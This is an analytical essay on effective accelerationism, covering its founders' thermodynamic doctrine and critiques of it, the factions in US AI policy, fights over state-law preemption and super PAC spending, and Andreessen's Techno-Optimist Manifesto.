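# Effective accelerationism and its political wing: aims, rhetoric and the dispute between confrontation and compromise

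## Who the accelerationists are and what they are arguing about

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement for faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, with little government interference. Four pseudonymous writers named it in an online newsletter in May 2022. Its adherents expect advanced AI to relieve problems such as poverty and war, and its founders tied that hope to a theory about thermodynamics. Within three years, venture capitalists, lobbyists and officials in Donald Trump's second administration were pursuing much of the same practical programme, though many of them never used the e/acc label.

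### An older word with several meanings

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick in England. The group drew on French theorists of the 1970s for the idea that capitalism dissolves every fixed social order, and that one might push this process further instead of resisting it. Land expected the process to end in machine intelligence that surpasses and eliminates humanity. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the whole tendency, coined the name "accelerationism" in a 2010 book. In a left-wing variant that followed, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued for taking over capitalist technology, including automation, to get beyond capitalism. E/acc keeps Land's enthusiasm for markets and machine intelligence but promises a good outcome for conscious life, whether human or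 artificial.

White supremacists have also used "accelerationism" since the late 2010s to mean violence intended to provoke racial conflict and bring society down. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called for accelerationism in this sense in his manifesto. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, takes the violent far right and e/acc together as signs that right-wing accelerationism persists. This grouping has some basis in intellectual history, since several analysts think the far right picked up the term through online circles around Land, but it is misleading as a guide to AI politics. The militants want the existing order to collapse, while people who lobby for faster AI want investment, data centres and a friendly government, all of which depend on that order.

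A critical article in Tech Policy Press describes accelerationism as a strategy shared by the American far right and what it calls the tech oligarchy, and defines the term as hastening the collapse of existing institutions. But wanting lighter regulation does not show that someone wants institutions to collapse. In AI policy, "accelerationist" usually means someone who works politically for faster AI development with few legal limits.

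### Three overlapping groups

The smallest group is the people who call themselves e/acc. The best-known is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, and the label is Verdon's own. Joining required little more than adding "e/acc" to a username or profile. Malcolm Collins, an advocate of higher birth rates who looked for allies in the movement, told The Independent that it did not seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. Such a network can spread a vocabulary quickly, but it has no staff to draft bills or visit senators' offices, so other people had to do that work.

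Accelerationists in the broad sense are a much larger group, and it is usually outsiders who call them that. In February 2025 Marketplace (2025), an American business news programme, used "AI accelerationists" for the Silicon Valley optimists pushing hardest for speed. The investor Songyee Yoon told the programme that there are degrees of accelerationism and that most people in tech want AI to improve in one way or another. On that reading the term covers nearly the whole industry, including companies that ask for regulation, so it also needs a political test. Anton Leicht's *Failing the Future*, an essay on AI politics from April 2026, describes accelerationists in the broader sense as people who want the rewards of advanced AI, and soon. The essay calls Leading the Future, an election-spending network launched in August 2025, a key accelerationist vehicle. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026),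 a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, puts the same network under "Tech Right" and notes that a campaign-finance tracker files it under "pro-innovation".

"Tech right" first referred to a broader political temperament. The essayist Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term in 2023, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). Hanania's essay *Understanding the Tech Right* applied it to technology figures such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, and described them as combining the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change. The essay is mostly about free markets, crime, biology and hostility to "wokeness". AI is a side topic, and Hanania remarked that some of the tech right thought the AI doomers had a good argument. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, writers on AI policy have mostly used the term more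 narrowly, for the technology investors and officials allied with the administration. The standard example is Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Another is Sriram Krishnan, also an investor, who joined the White House to work on AI.

One person can belong to all three groups. Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, added "e/acc" to a social media profile, helped fund Leading the Future and appears on Hanania's list. Musk is also on that list, but in 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. It therefore matters who chose the label, because a founder who writes "e/acc" beside a username has accepted a doctrine, or at least its slogan, while an official whom a journalist calls an accelerationist has accepted only the policies on that official's record.

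### The opponents

The accelerationists' opponents agree on even less. AI safety advocates want rules or research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. According to Gage, they believe that frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models, need binding rules now and that both parties must take responsibility for the issue. Much of their political money comes from within the AI industry, notably from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the October 2025 essay *The Devil You Know*, Leicht calls them perhaps the most pro-technology of the tech right's adversaries.

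Effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, partly overlaps with the AI safety camp. Many of its members work on AI risk, but others work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many AI safety advocates have no tie to EA. E/acc took shape partly in reaction to EA, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the name "e/acc" as a jab at the movement. The dispute is partly about method. Safety advocates want to avert grave risks before acting, while e/acc adherents answer that people learn what a technology does only by building it. This dispute gave rise to the accelerationists' stock insults, "doomer" for someone who fears catastrophe and "decel" for someone who wants to slow down.

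Populists are mainly concerned with power and livelihoods. Those on the left, as Gage describes them, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, and they want to make the industry's money a political liability for any politician who takes it. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund their campaigns. Right-wing populists such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also distrust large technology companies, and they draw on concerns about jobs, children's safety and new data centres. This is awkward for accelerationists because right-wing populists belong to the same governing coalition as the tech right. Vice President JD Vance acknowledged the strain in March 2025 at a summit organised by Andreessen Horowitz, where he spoke as "a proud member of both tribes", meaning the techno-optimists and the populist right.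 NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* reported the speech as an attempt to mend a rift between people like Musk and people like Bannon.

Another camp, strongest in universities and civil-society groups, focuses on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Many of these critics regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Two of the best known, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, place effective altruism in a family of Silicon Valley ideologies, and Torres counts e/acc as an extension of that family. On this view, accelerationists are closely related to the effective altruists they treat as their chief enemies.

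The number of camps in the debate depends on how one divides it. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort it by the stories people tell about risk and find three dominant groups: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars. Gage sorts it by political influence and finds six factions, including left and right populists and "pragmatists" who shape the text of bills but stay out of campaigns. Gage's division is more useful for the politics of 2025 and 2026 because populists reach voters whom the older factions do not.

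It is odd that Sacks and others have directed so many of their attacks at safety advocates, when populists are often more hostile to AI. Leicht gives several explanations in *The Devil You Know*. Some of the animosity comes from an old dispute within Silicon Valley, and some is a response to real mistakes and hasty alliances by the safety movement. Leicht thinks people underrate convenience as an explanation. No Republican politicians are effective altruists, so attacking effective altruists causes no conflict inside the party, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or children's mental health would start a fight with powerful Republican lawmakers. Leicht infers this from incentives, not from anyone's admission, but it fits the pattern of targets well.

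### Where American AI rules come from

A state legislature can pass an AI law by simple majorities and the governor's signature, often within a single yearly session. In most states one party holds both the legislature and the governorship, which makes this easier. Congress is slower because a federal bill must pass both chambers and reach the president, and 41 of the 100 senators can block most legislation. The president can also act alone through an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies. An order can take effect at once, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. The president cannot cancel a state law by declaring it void in an order, but can use one to direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court, or to direct agencies to attach conditions to grants where Congress has allowed them to.

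Preemption is the legal tool for overriding state laws. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Two politicians who both say they favour preemption can want opposite things, because it can take different forms. A moratorium stops states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set period without supplying any federal rules, which is why Leicht calls it "empty" preemption. A national framework replaces the state laws with federal ones, which may be strict or very thin.

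Accelerationists care more about state laws than about most federal proposals because state laws actually pass. New York, for example, has enacted a safety law for developers of the most capable models. A company cannot easily build a separate version of its model for each state, so a strict law in one large state may set the practice nationwide. The White House presented its framework as an answer to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". According to Gage, the backers of Leading the Future also believe that regulation protects established companies from newcomers and helps China, so one federal law should replace the state laws. Defenders of state action reply that as long as Congress does nothing, a moratorium on state laws removes the only rules there are. By December 2025, the effort to stop states from writing their own rules had become the main controversy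 around Sacks, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceDaily.

The two arenas also call for different tactics. Accelerationists who want no new federal rules can usually win by delay, since Congress passes few of them anyway. To preempt state rules, they need Congress to pass a law, which normally takes votes from both parties in the Senate, so they can hardly succeed without allies.

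### What a super PAC may do

Part of the contest takes place in elections. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future had amassed $100 million by August 2025 and aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. It may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

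The playbook in that title belongs to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent heavily against a few critics of the industry, and their defeats persuaded other politicians that the subject was not worth the risk. Leicht argues that this worked because crypto had low salience, meaning that few people outside the industry cared about it when choosing a candidate. Politicians therefore lost nothing by giving way. AI affects jobs, children and electricity bills, so a candidate may gain more by opposing the industry than its money can take away, and can campaign on having been its target. The tech right also lacks a bloc of voters to make up the difference, because there are not many software engineers and they are concentrated in places that Republicans do not expect to win. Its influence rests on expertise, money and access, which matter most when the public is not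 paying attention.

### Confrontation, compromise and language

Accelerationists disagree about what to do in this position. Some favour confrontation, which means opposing nearly every AI rule and defeating or discrediting the people who propose them. They had reason for confidence in the autumn of 2025, when they had allies in the White House and a large election fund. Leicht sums up their mood as "why compromise, when we hold all the cards". Delay has also helped them. Even Leicht, who criticises the strategy, allowed in April 2026 that accelerationists had used it to fight opponents of AI to a draw, with neither a moratorium nor substantive regulation.

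Others favour an incremental approach, accepting some rules and working with moderate lawmakers to secure lasting conditions for fast development. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* proposed one version, in which accelerationists and safety advocates would agree on preemption before populists sidelined both. The disagreement is largely about whether broad regulation is coming whatever the industry does. If it is, people who spend the intervening years denying any need for it will have little say in what it contains. If public anger fades, or the benefits of AI arrive in time to win voters over, the industry will have made early concessions unnecessarily.

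The movement's language also bears on the choice between confrontation and compromise. E/acc grew up on social media, where mocking "doomers" and "decels" won attention, and the tech right brought some of that style into government. In November 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported on Sacks's claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against AI. Such talk may rally supporters and donors. It may also alienate a legislator whose vote is needed to pass preemption, and who wants one modest safety rule and doesn't see that as doomerism. The effect is hard to measure because the insults coincide with campaign money and with voters growing warier of AI for other reasons. If a lawmaker publicly objects to the rhetoric or cites it as a reason for refusing a deal, that is better evidence of its effect than a lost vote.

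## 2022 to 2023: The founding doctrine

The founders of effective accelerationism worked out their doctrine in late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the live audio rooms on what is now X. Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, was a quantum computing researcher at Google. Another founder, known as bayeslord, recalled audiences of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. The group bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates, and Verdon credited a friend called Zesty with the movement's name. These recollections come from a March 2023 conversation the two men had with the investor Marc Andreessen, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

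In May 2022 Verdon, bayeslord and two other pseudonymous users, zestular and creatine_cycle, put their ideas into a newsletter. The early manifesto, quoted by Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*, described the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". According to the manifesto, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", and the aim was to bring on a "technocapital singularity", at which markets and machines advance beyond human understanding. That July, Verdon and bayeslord explained the reasoning in more detail in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

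Both texts are brief and leave much unargued. Bayeslord said the founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they published bare principles and then found that vagueness gave critics less to attack. In July 2026, Verdon gave another reason to read the texts with caution. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, that social media rewarded extremes, so he had taken the position farthest from the AI safety camp's, whatever his own opinion was, and had used Jezos as an "instrumental character". A Jezos post is therefore weak evidence of what Verdon believes, and the *Notes* and the long interviews are better evidence.

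Verdon also had a doctrinal reason to fight over mood as well as policy. He holds that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, so dwelling on AI catastrophe makes one more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for a belief that makes itself true. Expectations sometimes work this way, as in a bank run, but engineers also prevent accidents by imagining them. If Verdon is right, warning of disaster is itself harmful, and it is hard to see what compromise one could offer the people who do it.

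### From heat to markets

The argument in the *Notes* starts with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Living things take it in as sunlight or food, use it to maintain and copy themselves, and give off heat. Verdon and bayeslord take the idea of "dissipative adaptation" from the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to capture and use up more of the energy around it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better. On their account, life replicates because two organisms use up free energy faster than one, and evolution is a special case of the same rule.

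The authors treat intelligence as evolutionary adaptation on a shorter timescale. An animal with a brain can spot a new source of food in seconds, while evolution takes generations to find one. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of size and complexity. They place "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, above individual minds. Like Land, they call capitalism itself a form of intelligence, because capital tends to flow to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole.

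The *Notes* then move from describing the world to advising people to follow the "will of the universe", help civilisation to grow, and seek energy beyond the Earth. Verdon applied this reasoning in a Jezos post, quoted by Mother Jones, that called giving to charity "a waste", since a charity is not a growing organism in the way a corporation is, and recommended investing in start-ups.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is part of the argument because growth needs discoveries. Verdon told Manifold that the rate of discovery depends on how many highly intelligent minds are running in parallel, each with some chance of a breakthrough. Exceptionally gifted physicists have not yet made nuclear fusion a practical source of power, but he expects that enough artificial intelligence would. More energy could then run more AI. This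 part of the case is plausible and does not depend on thermodynamics.

### What England's inequality shows

The physics behind the doctrine is real, but narrower than the founders' use of it. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) considered a single *E. coli* bacterium in warm nutrient broth. About twenty minutes later, the broth almost certainly contains two bacteria. The laws that govern individual particles allow the reverse, in which one cell falls apart into exactly the food it came from, but this is extremely unlikely.

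England worked out how this unlikelihood relates to heat. For any two microscopic arrangements of the particles, the step back is less probable than the step forward by a factor of exp(−βΔQ), where ΔQ is the heat that the forward step releases and β is one divided by the temperature, in units of energy. Averaging over all the arrangements that count as one cell or as two gives an inequality:

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln π(II→I) + ΔS_int ≥ 0

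Here ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released into the surroundings, π(II→I) is the probability that the two-cell state reverts to the one-cell state within one division time, and ΔS_int is the system's internal entropy change. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees. Since π(II→I) is tiny, its logarithm is a large negative number, and the heat and internal entropy change together must be large enough to offset it. A change that is very hard to undo must therefore produce a minimum amount of entropy.

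England then calculated the minimum heat that copying must release for *E. coli* and for self-copying RNA and DNA. The chemical bonds in a protein last about 600 years in water, so a bacterium is very unlikely to dissolve within twenty minutes. This irreversibility requires about 75 units of heat per bond in the new cell, and the internal entropy adds at most about 10 more. The measured heat is 220 units, so *E. coli* releases less than three times the physical minimum. For an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, the minimum is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that its minimum would be 16, more than the same reaction releases. England found this intriguing because biologists already had other reasons to think that RNA came before DNA when life began.

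The inequality sets a minimum amount of dissipation for a change that happens, but it doesn't rank possible futures by how much energy they use. Its exponential factor compares a process with its own reverse, whereas the *Notes* appear to read it as comparing one possible future with another. A stack of dry firewood would release a lot of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a shed for decades because nothing sets it alight. Dissipative adaptation, a later and more speculative proposal of England's, concerns how matter tends to arrange itself when an outside source supplies energy, and the inequality does not establish it as a universal law.

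Other physicists have taken England's work seriously without drawing the founders' conclusion. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives a similar relation from different assumptions and credits him with "serious physical ideas". One consequence it gives is that the laws of physics permit a replicator to grow faster if it dissipates more heat. *Origins of Life* (2017) places England's approach alongside the older, still hypothetical idea that a principle of maximum entropy production could drive the formation and evolution of living systems.

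Even the link between heat and growth is disputed. England's 2013 version of the result is usually written Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ), where Δs_tot is the entropy that one act of copying produces, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which it turns back into its original ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended this to a population of n replicators and found an extra term, ln n, on the right-hand side. The entropy required for each copy would then rise without limit as the population grows, which is impossible for any real organism, so the two rates cannot both stay constant. In practice a dead bacterium decays into waste, not back into broth, through a separate process with no fixed thermodynamic relation to growth. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory behind England's work and rejects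 only this application of it.

Companies are even further from anything England calculated. England stressed that "self-replication" exists only relative to an observer who has decided what counts as a copy, and nobody has estimated the probability that two firms revert to one firm and its raw materials. A star dissipates far more energy than any civilisation but is not intelligent. The founders are making an analogy when they treat markets as the latest product of thermodynamics. The analogy may suggest ideas about how economies adapt, but England's mathematics does not support it.

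### Measuring progress in watts

For a measure of progress Verdon uses the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation commands energy on the scale of a planet, Type II of a star and Type III of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous number:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

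P is power in watts. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K, and Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K is (13.3 − 6) / 10, or about 0.73. Type I would need 500 times as much power. Reaching it would take ln 500 / ln 1.03, or roughly 210 years, at 3% annual growth, and about 65 years at 10%.

World energy use has never grown by 10% a year for anywhere near 65 years. A Type I civilisation on the Earth's surface would also release about 20 watts of heat per square metre, around five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, unless its power came from sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway. Verdon talks of moving many computers to a "Dyson swarm", a cloud of satellites around the Sun, and something like it would be almost necessary at these levels of consumption.

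The Kardashev scale measures how much energy people use, but not what they get for it. If every household replaced its heater with a more efficient one and changed nothing else, K would fall. Verdon founded a company, Extropic, to build chips that use far less energy, and he talked to Manifold about getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He said there that he ultimately wants to maximise a civilisation's total intelligence, which is its power use multiplied by its intelligence per watt. A 10,000-fold gain in efficiency would increase that total as much as a rise of 0.4 in K, but would not change K itself. The scale is therefore a rough proxy even for Verdon's own goal, and it does not measure how well people live.

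### Many AIs or a few

The doctrine's case against regulation relies more on evolution than on thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. They extend this to companies, technologies and policies. A regulator who imposes one approach, they argue, removes variation and has to predict the behaviour of a chaotic economy from simple models and poor information. If the regulator is mistaken or corrupt, everyone suffers the consequences. Verdon's example in 2023 was the pandemic, when American states tried different policies and could compare the results, while China committed to one.

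This is a respectable argument for decentralisation, and it resembles what many economists have said about central planning. However, "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success in leaving descendants. A varied population gets better at whatever its surroundings reward, which may be bad for everybody else, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

Verdon also argues that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or government far ahead of the others could predict and manipulate them. He calls such a dominant system a "singleton". He expects many AIs of similar strength to keep one another in check, so he favours open-source models and wants a "Second Amendment" for computing power, a right to own AI hardware modelled on the American right to bear arms. Bayeslord argued in the 2023 conversation that when companies keep their best models on their own servers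 and sell only access, a wide gap opens between those systems and everyone's defences, and anyone who builds or obtains a comparable model for harmful purposes gains a great deal. If capabilities spread, the rest of society can adapt to them as they arrive.

A fear of world government lies behind this. Bayeslord traced it to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered global surveillance and policing as protection against technologies that could let a small group destroy civilisation. Verdon and Hsu argued in 2026 that stopping dangerous AI would require control over every laboratory and every stock of chips on Earth, since a single country that carried on would win. They argued that whoever held that control could rule everyone, and that the position would attract people who wanted to. This is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide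 ban, but it has little force against a law that makes a large developer publish a safety plan or report accidents. Most of the bills that accelerationists went on to fight were closer to that kind of law.

The main reply to the competing-AIs argument is that competition can reward unsafe systems. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that releases immediately. If the untested model then helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so the seller does not pay for the risk. Selection among the AIs themselves could also favor unsafe systems. In the comments on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (Mowshowitz, 2023), one reader reasoned that no agent with goals of its own should ever create agents that can copy and modify themselves, because they would come back to outcompete it. Another predicted that competitive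 environments would select against this sort of caution.

Verdon argues that the way to counter a dangerous AI is to give defenders a better one. Whether that works depends on the threat. A capable AI could find a software flaw before an attacker does, and the company can sometimes fix it within days. Against a new pathogen, defenders have to make a vaccine and deliver it to millions of people, which takes months even if an AI designs the vaccine in an afternoon.

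Hsu raised a subtler objection in the interview. He suggested that AI safety advocates would accept as much variation as possible if somebody kept the risk of catastrophe very low. Verdon replied that this was impossible, because suppressing extreme events also suppresses breakthroughs. His reply is too categorical, since aviation authorities have made crashes very rare without ending the development of new aircraft, even if their rules do slow some designs down. Variation also helps only when something survives to learn from the failures. An investor with fifty start-ups can survive losing forty of them, but humanity has no second population to replace the first.

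An unregulated market may also fail to produce the balance that Verdon wants. Bayeslord said in 2023 that if models kept improving with more computing power, the next few years would bring more centralisation. Verdon expected the benefits of size to run out and small developers to win in the end. By July 2026 he was complaining that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had nothing to match Anthropic's model Mythos, and was urging people to join rival laboratories. On his own account, then, competition had allowed one company to get well ahead. Keeping AI power dispersed might take deliberate policy, such as antitrust enforcement or public computing centres, and the founders' texts contain little guidance on that.

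Verdon told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He reasoned that the top of a large system should exert very little control because very little information reaches it, and he gave the Federal Reserve's single interest-rate decision as a model. He was open to regulation in principle ("Maybe we can have some regulation for AI") but offered nothing specific enough to legislate. He thought every current proposal had the wrong scope and preferred no regulation until people understood the technology better.

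### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were sound and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. A reader who commented beneath the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the will of the universe is for the patient's body to return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry and still be wrong to refuse treatment. Philosophers since David Hume have argued more generally that statements about what is do not, on their own, entail statements about what ought to be.

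Verdon usually answers that resistance is futile. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," he told Hsu, and his slogan "accelerate or die" presents the choice as one between joining in and fading out. But if progress were unstoppable, it would not need a movement, and Verdon said in the same interview that without his efforts "we would have pretty bad outcomes". In 2023 he had warned that a sufficiently pessimistic culture could keep humanity from ever reaching the stars. A weaker claim, that people in a competitive world who refuse a powerful technology may lose out to those who adopt it, is easier to defend. It gives a country a prudential reason not to fall behind, and gives rivals a reason to agree on common limits if they can verify them.

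Verdon also objects to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, which he associates with effective altruism. He regards pain and pleasure as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, and proposes maximising what they signal, which he calls persistence. He says that pursuing pleasure directly leads to slot machines and drugs, whereas physicists can measure persistence and energy use. He compares critics who find this inhuman to those who scolded Galileo for denying that the Earth was the centre of the universe.

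Verdon's complaint about utilitarianism has some merit, since utilitarians do have trouble with the happy drug addict. But a quantity isn't valuable just because it is easy to measure, and Verdon doesn't apply his own standard consistently. He criticises people who seize power in centralised institutions as "parasites", yet a successful parasite does well by his standard, because it persists and captures energy very efficiently. He can condemn it only by appealing to some further value, such as freedom or the welfare of the host, that doesn't come from thermodynamics.

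Most of the movement's politics does not depend on its physics. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces a post in which Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator and put "e/acc" in his profile, describes the movement as nonpartisan technological optimism that aims to create "as much human abundance as possible". That is an ordinary moral aim, and one can argue for it with evidence about medicine and growth. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White argues that effective altruism and e/acc alike give only a "thin philosophical veneer" to the technology industry's old impulses. This is probably a fair description of many investors. It fits Verdon less well, because his writing about the thermodynamic disadvantages of unconscious machines suggests that he wanted more than lower taxes and fewer rules.

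### Whether machines should replace people

The most contentious part of the *Notes* says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that some of its authors, Verdon included, consider themselves post-humanists. It argues that consciousness would have to move into something other than living tissue to spread to the stars, and compares loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

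Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears that it will cause human extinction, concluded that Verdon supports actions likely to kill everyone and thinks that result would be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of this, doubted that there was much to debate, because the two sides seemed to expect the same outcome and to differ only over whether it was terrible. Several readers objected that this was unfair. Another reader posted a friend's defence of Verdon without endorsing it. The friend argued that Verdon did not expect AI to wipe out humanity, since a world with less consciousness would be worse by Verdon's own standards. The friend also described e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default", which relies on markets to keep AI useful because killing the customers would be an enormous economic loss.

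Verdon and bayeslord offered a version of this defence in the *Notes*, writing that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but feel nothing, because conscious systems would outcompete them. They gave no evidence, and another of Mowshowitz's readers remarked that there isn't much on either side. If Verdon and bayeslord are wrong, a civilisation of unfeeling machines could climb the Kardashev scale indefinitely and still count as a success by the doctrine's own measure.

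In the 2026 interview, Hsu asked Verdon about people who want humans to remain at the centre of things and would accept nothing as compensation for their loss. Verdon said he understood the wish, which he considered a bias that evolution had built in. In his account, humans who stay as they are would slowly become less fit and die out. Others might redesign their genes with the help of AI or merge with machines, and some purely artificial minds would go their own way. He expected all of this to happen and was "at peace" with it. He also said he wanted a symbiotic outcome, that the possibilities of biological brains were "totally underexplored", and that present AI systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves.

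Verdon does not count the end of unmodified humanity as a decisive loss, and his doctrine, which values persistence and intelligence in any material, gives him no reason to. This evidence does not show that he wants people dead, but his indifference may still alarm anyone who wants their grandchildren to live recognisably human lives.

Adherents disagree widely about this. Mowshowitz, who is hostile to the movement, reported from surveys that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people who put the label in their profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon. The figure is loose, but other accounts also describe a division. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor wrote that most adherents are apolitical, like new technology, think a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely and see slowing AI as like holding back penicillin. Another replied that many openly saw AI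 as humanity's successor.

Part of the dispute is about what words mean. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes e/acc as a continuation of the extropian mailing lists, which had long discussed space expansion and "mind uploading", the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Verdon said in the 2026 interview that he would upload himself. A believer in uploading may count the result as survival, while someone who thinks the copy is not the person will call it replacement, so the two could read the same sentence of the *Notes* and reach opposite conclusions about its aims. Mowshowitz advised adherents with more moderate views to give up the label and state those views directly.

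## 2023: Investors adopt the cause and the first dissent appears

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, first heard of e/acc in late 2022 and took it for a fringe novelty among bored tech workers. A year later he described a party in a three-storey San Francisco nightclub, where hundreds of people danced beneath a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". According to Roose in *The Automation Race*, the party was called "Keep AI Open", and the musician Grimes played a DJ set.

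In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than a thousand people signed at first, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. Some onlookers suspected the leading laboratories of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, because a large company can employ lawyers and testers to satisfy a licensing agency, while a small start-up may have to give up.

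Nadia Asparouhova, a writer on technology culture, offered a deeper explanation for e/acc in The New Atlantis. In earlier technological revolutions, she argued, builders championed their technology for years before anyone reckoned with its harms. With AI, the builders themselves were already warning of disaster, and e/acc adherents found this timidity disheartening. Many also resented how the public had treated them since the 2016 presidential election, when people stopped admiring young founders and began blaming them for political strife and damage to teenagers' mental health. Verdon spoke of engineers at large companies who had learned to hate themselves, and said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

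Asparouhova's account explains why people who didn't work on AI joined in, which the threat of licensing cannot. However, she sympathizes with the movement and gives less weight to money. Venture funding had crashed in 2022 and AI was the industry's best prospect, so investors had a financial reason to oppose a pause as well as an emotional one.

She also recorded an early complaint about the movement's tone. In a March 2023 audio discussion, Grimes told the founders, "You are freaking people out." Grimes said they were causing panic at non-profits and prompting people there to push for regulation while the powerful looked on. Bayeslord protested that the founders supported work on making AI reliable and only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

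### Andreessen's manifesto

On 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen posted the cause's most widely read text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on his firm's website. It is a series of short declarations in which the words "we believe" appear more than a hundred times. He called the position accelerationism himself.

Andreessen thinks everything good depends on growth, which comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, because populations in rich countries are falling and resources have limits. He thinks free markets should direct technology, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner could collect it. This last point, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the strongest part of the essay.

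Elsewhere he infers too much from sound economics. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate describes how producers and customers divide the gains, and does not subtract harm to third parties. Nordhaus has written extensively about such harm, and won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change.

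Andreessen also says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage implies that people can gain by trading with someone who is better than they are at everything, but not that they can earn a living from the trade. For example, horses could still pull loads after farmers bought tractors, but their work was seldom worth the cost of their feed.

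Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the level of energy consumption that "we" have, and then multiply it by 1,000. If "we" means Americans, who use roughly 10 kilowatts each, eight billion people would use about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or eight times the threshold for a Type I civilisation on the Kardashev scale. Andreessen expects nuclear fission and fusion to make growth on this scale clean. They would avoid carbon dioxide emissions but still release heat, around 150 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 240 watts per square metre that the planet absorbs from the Sun.

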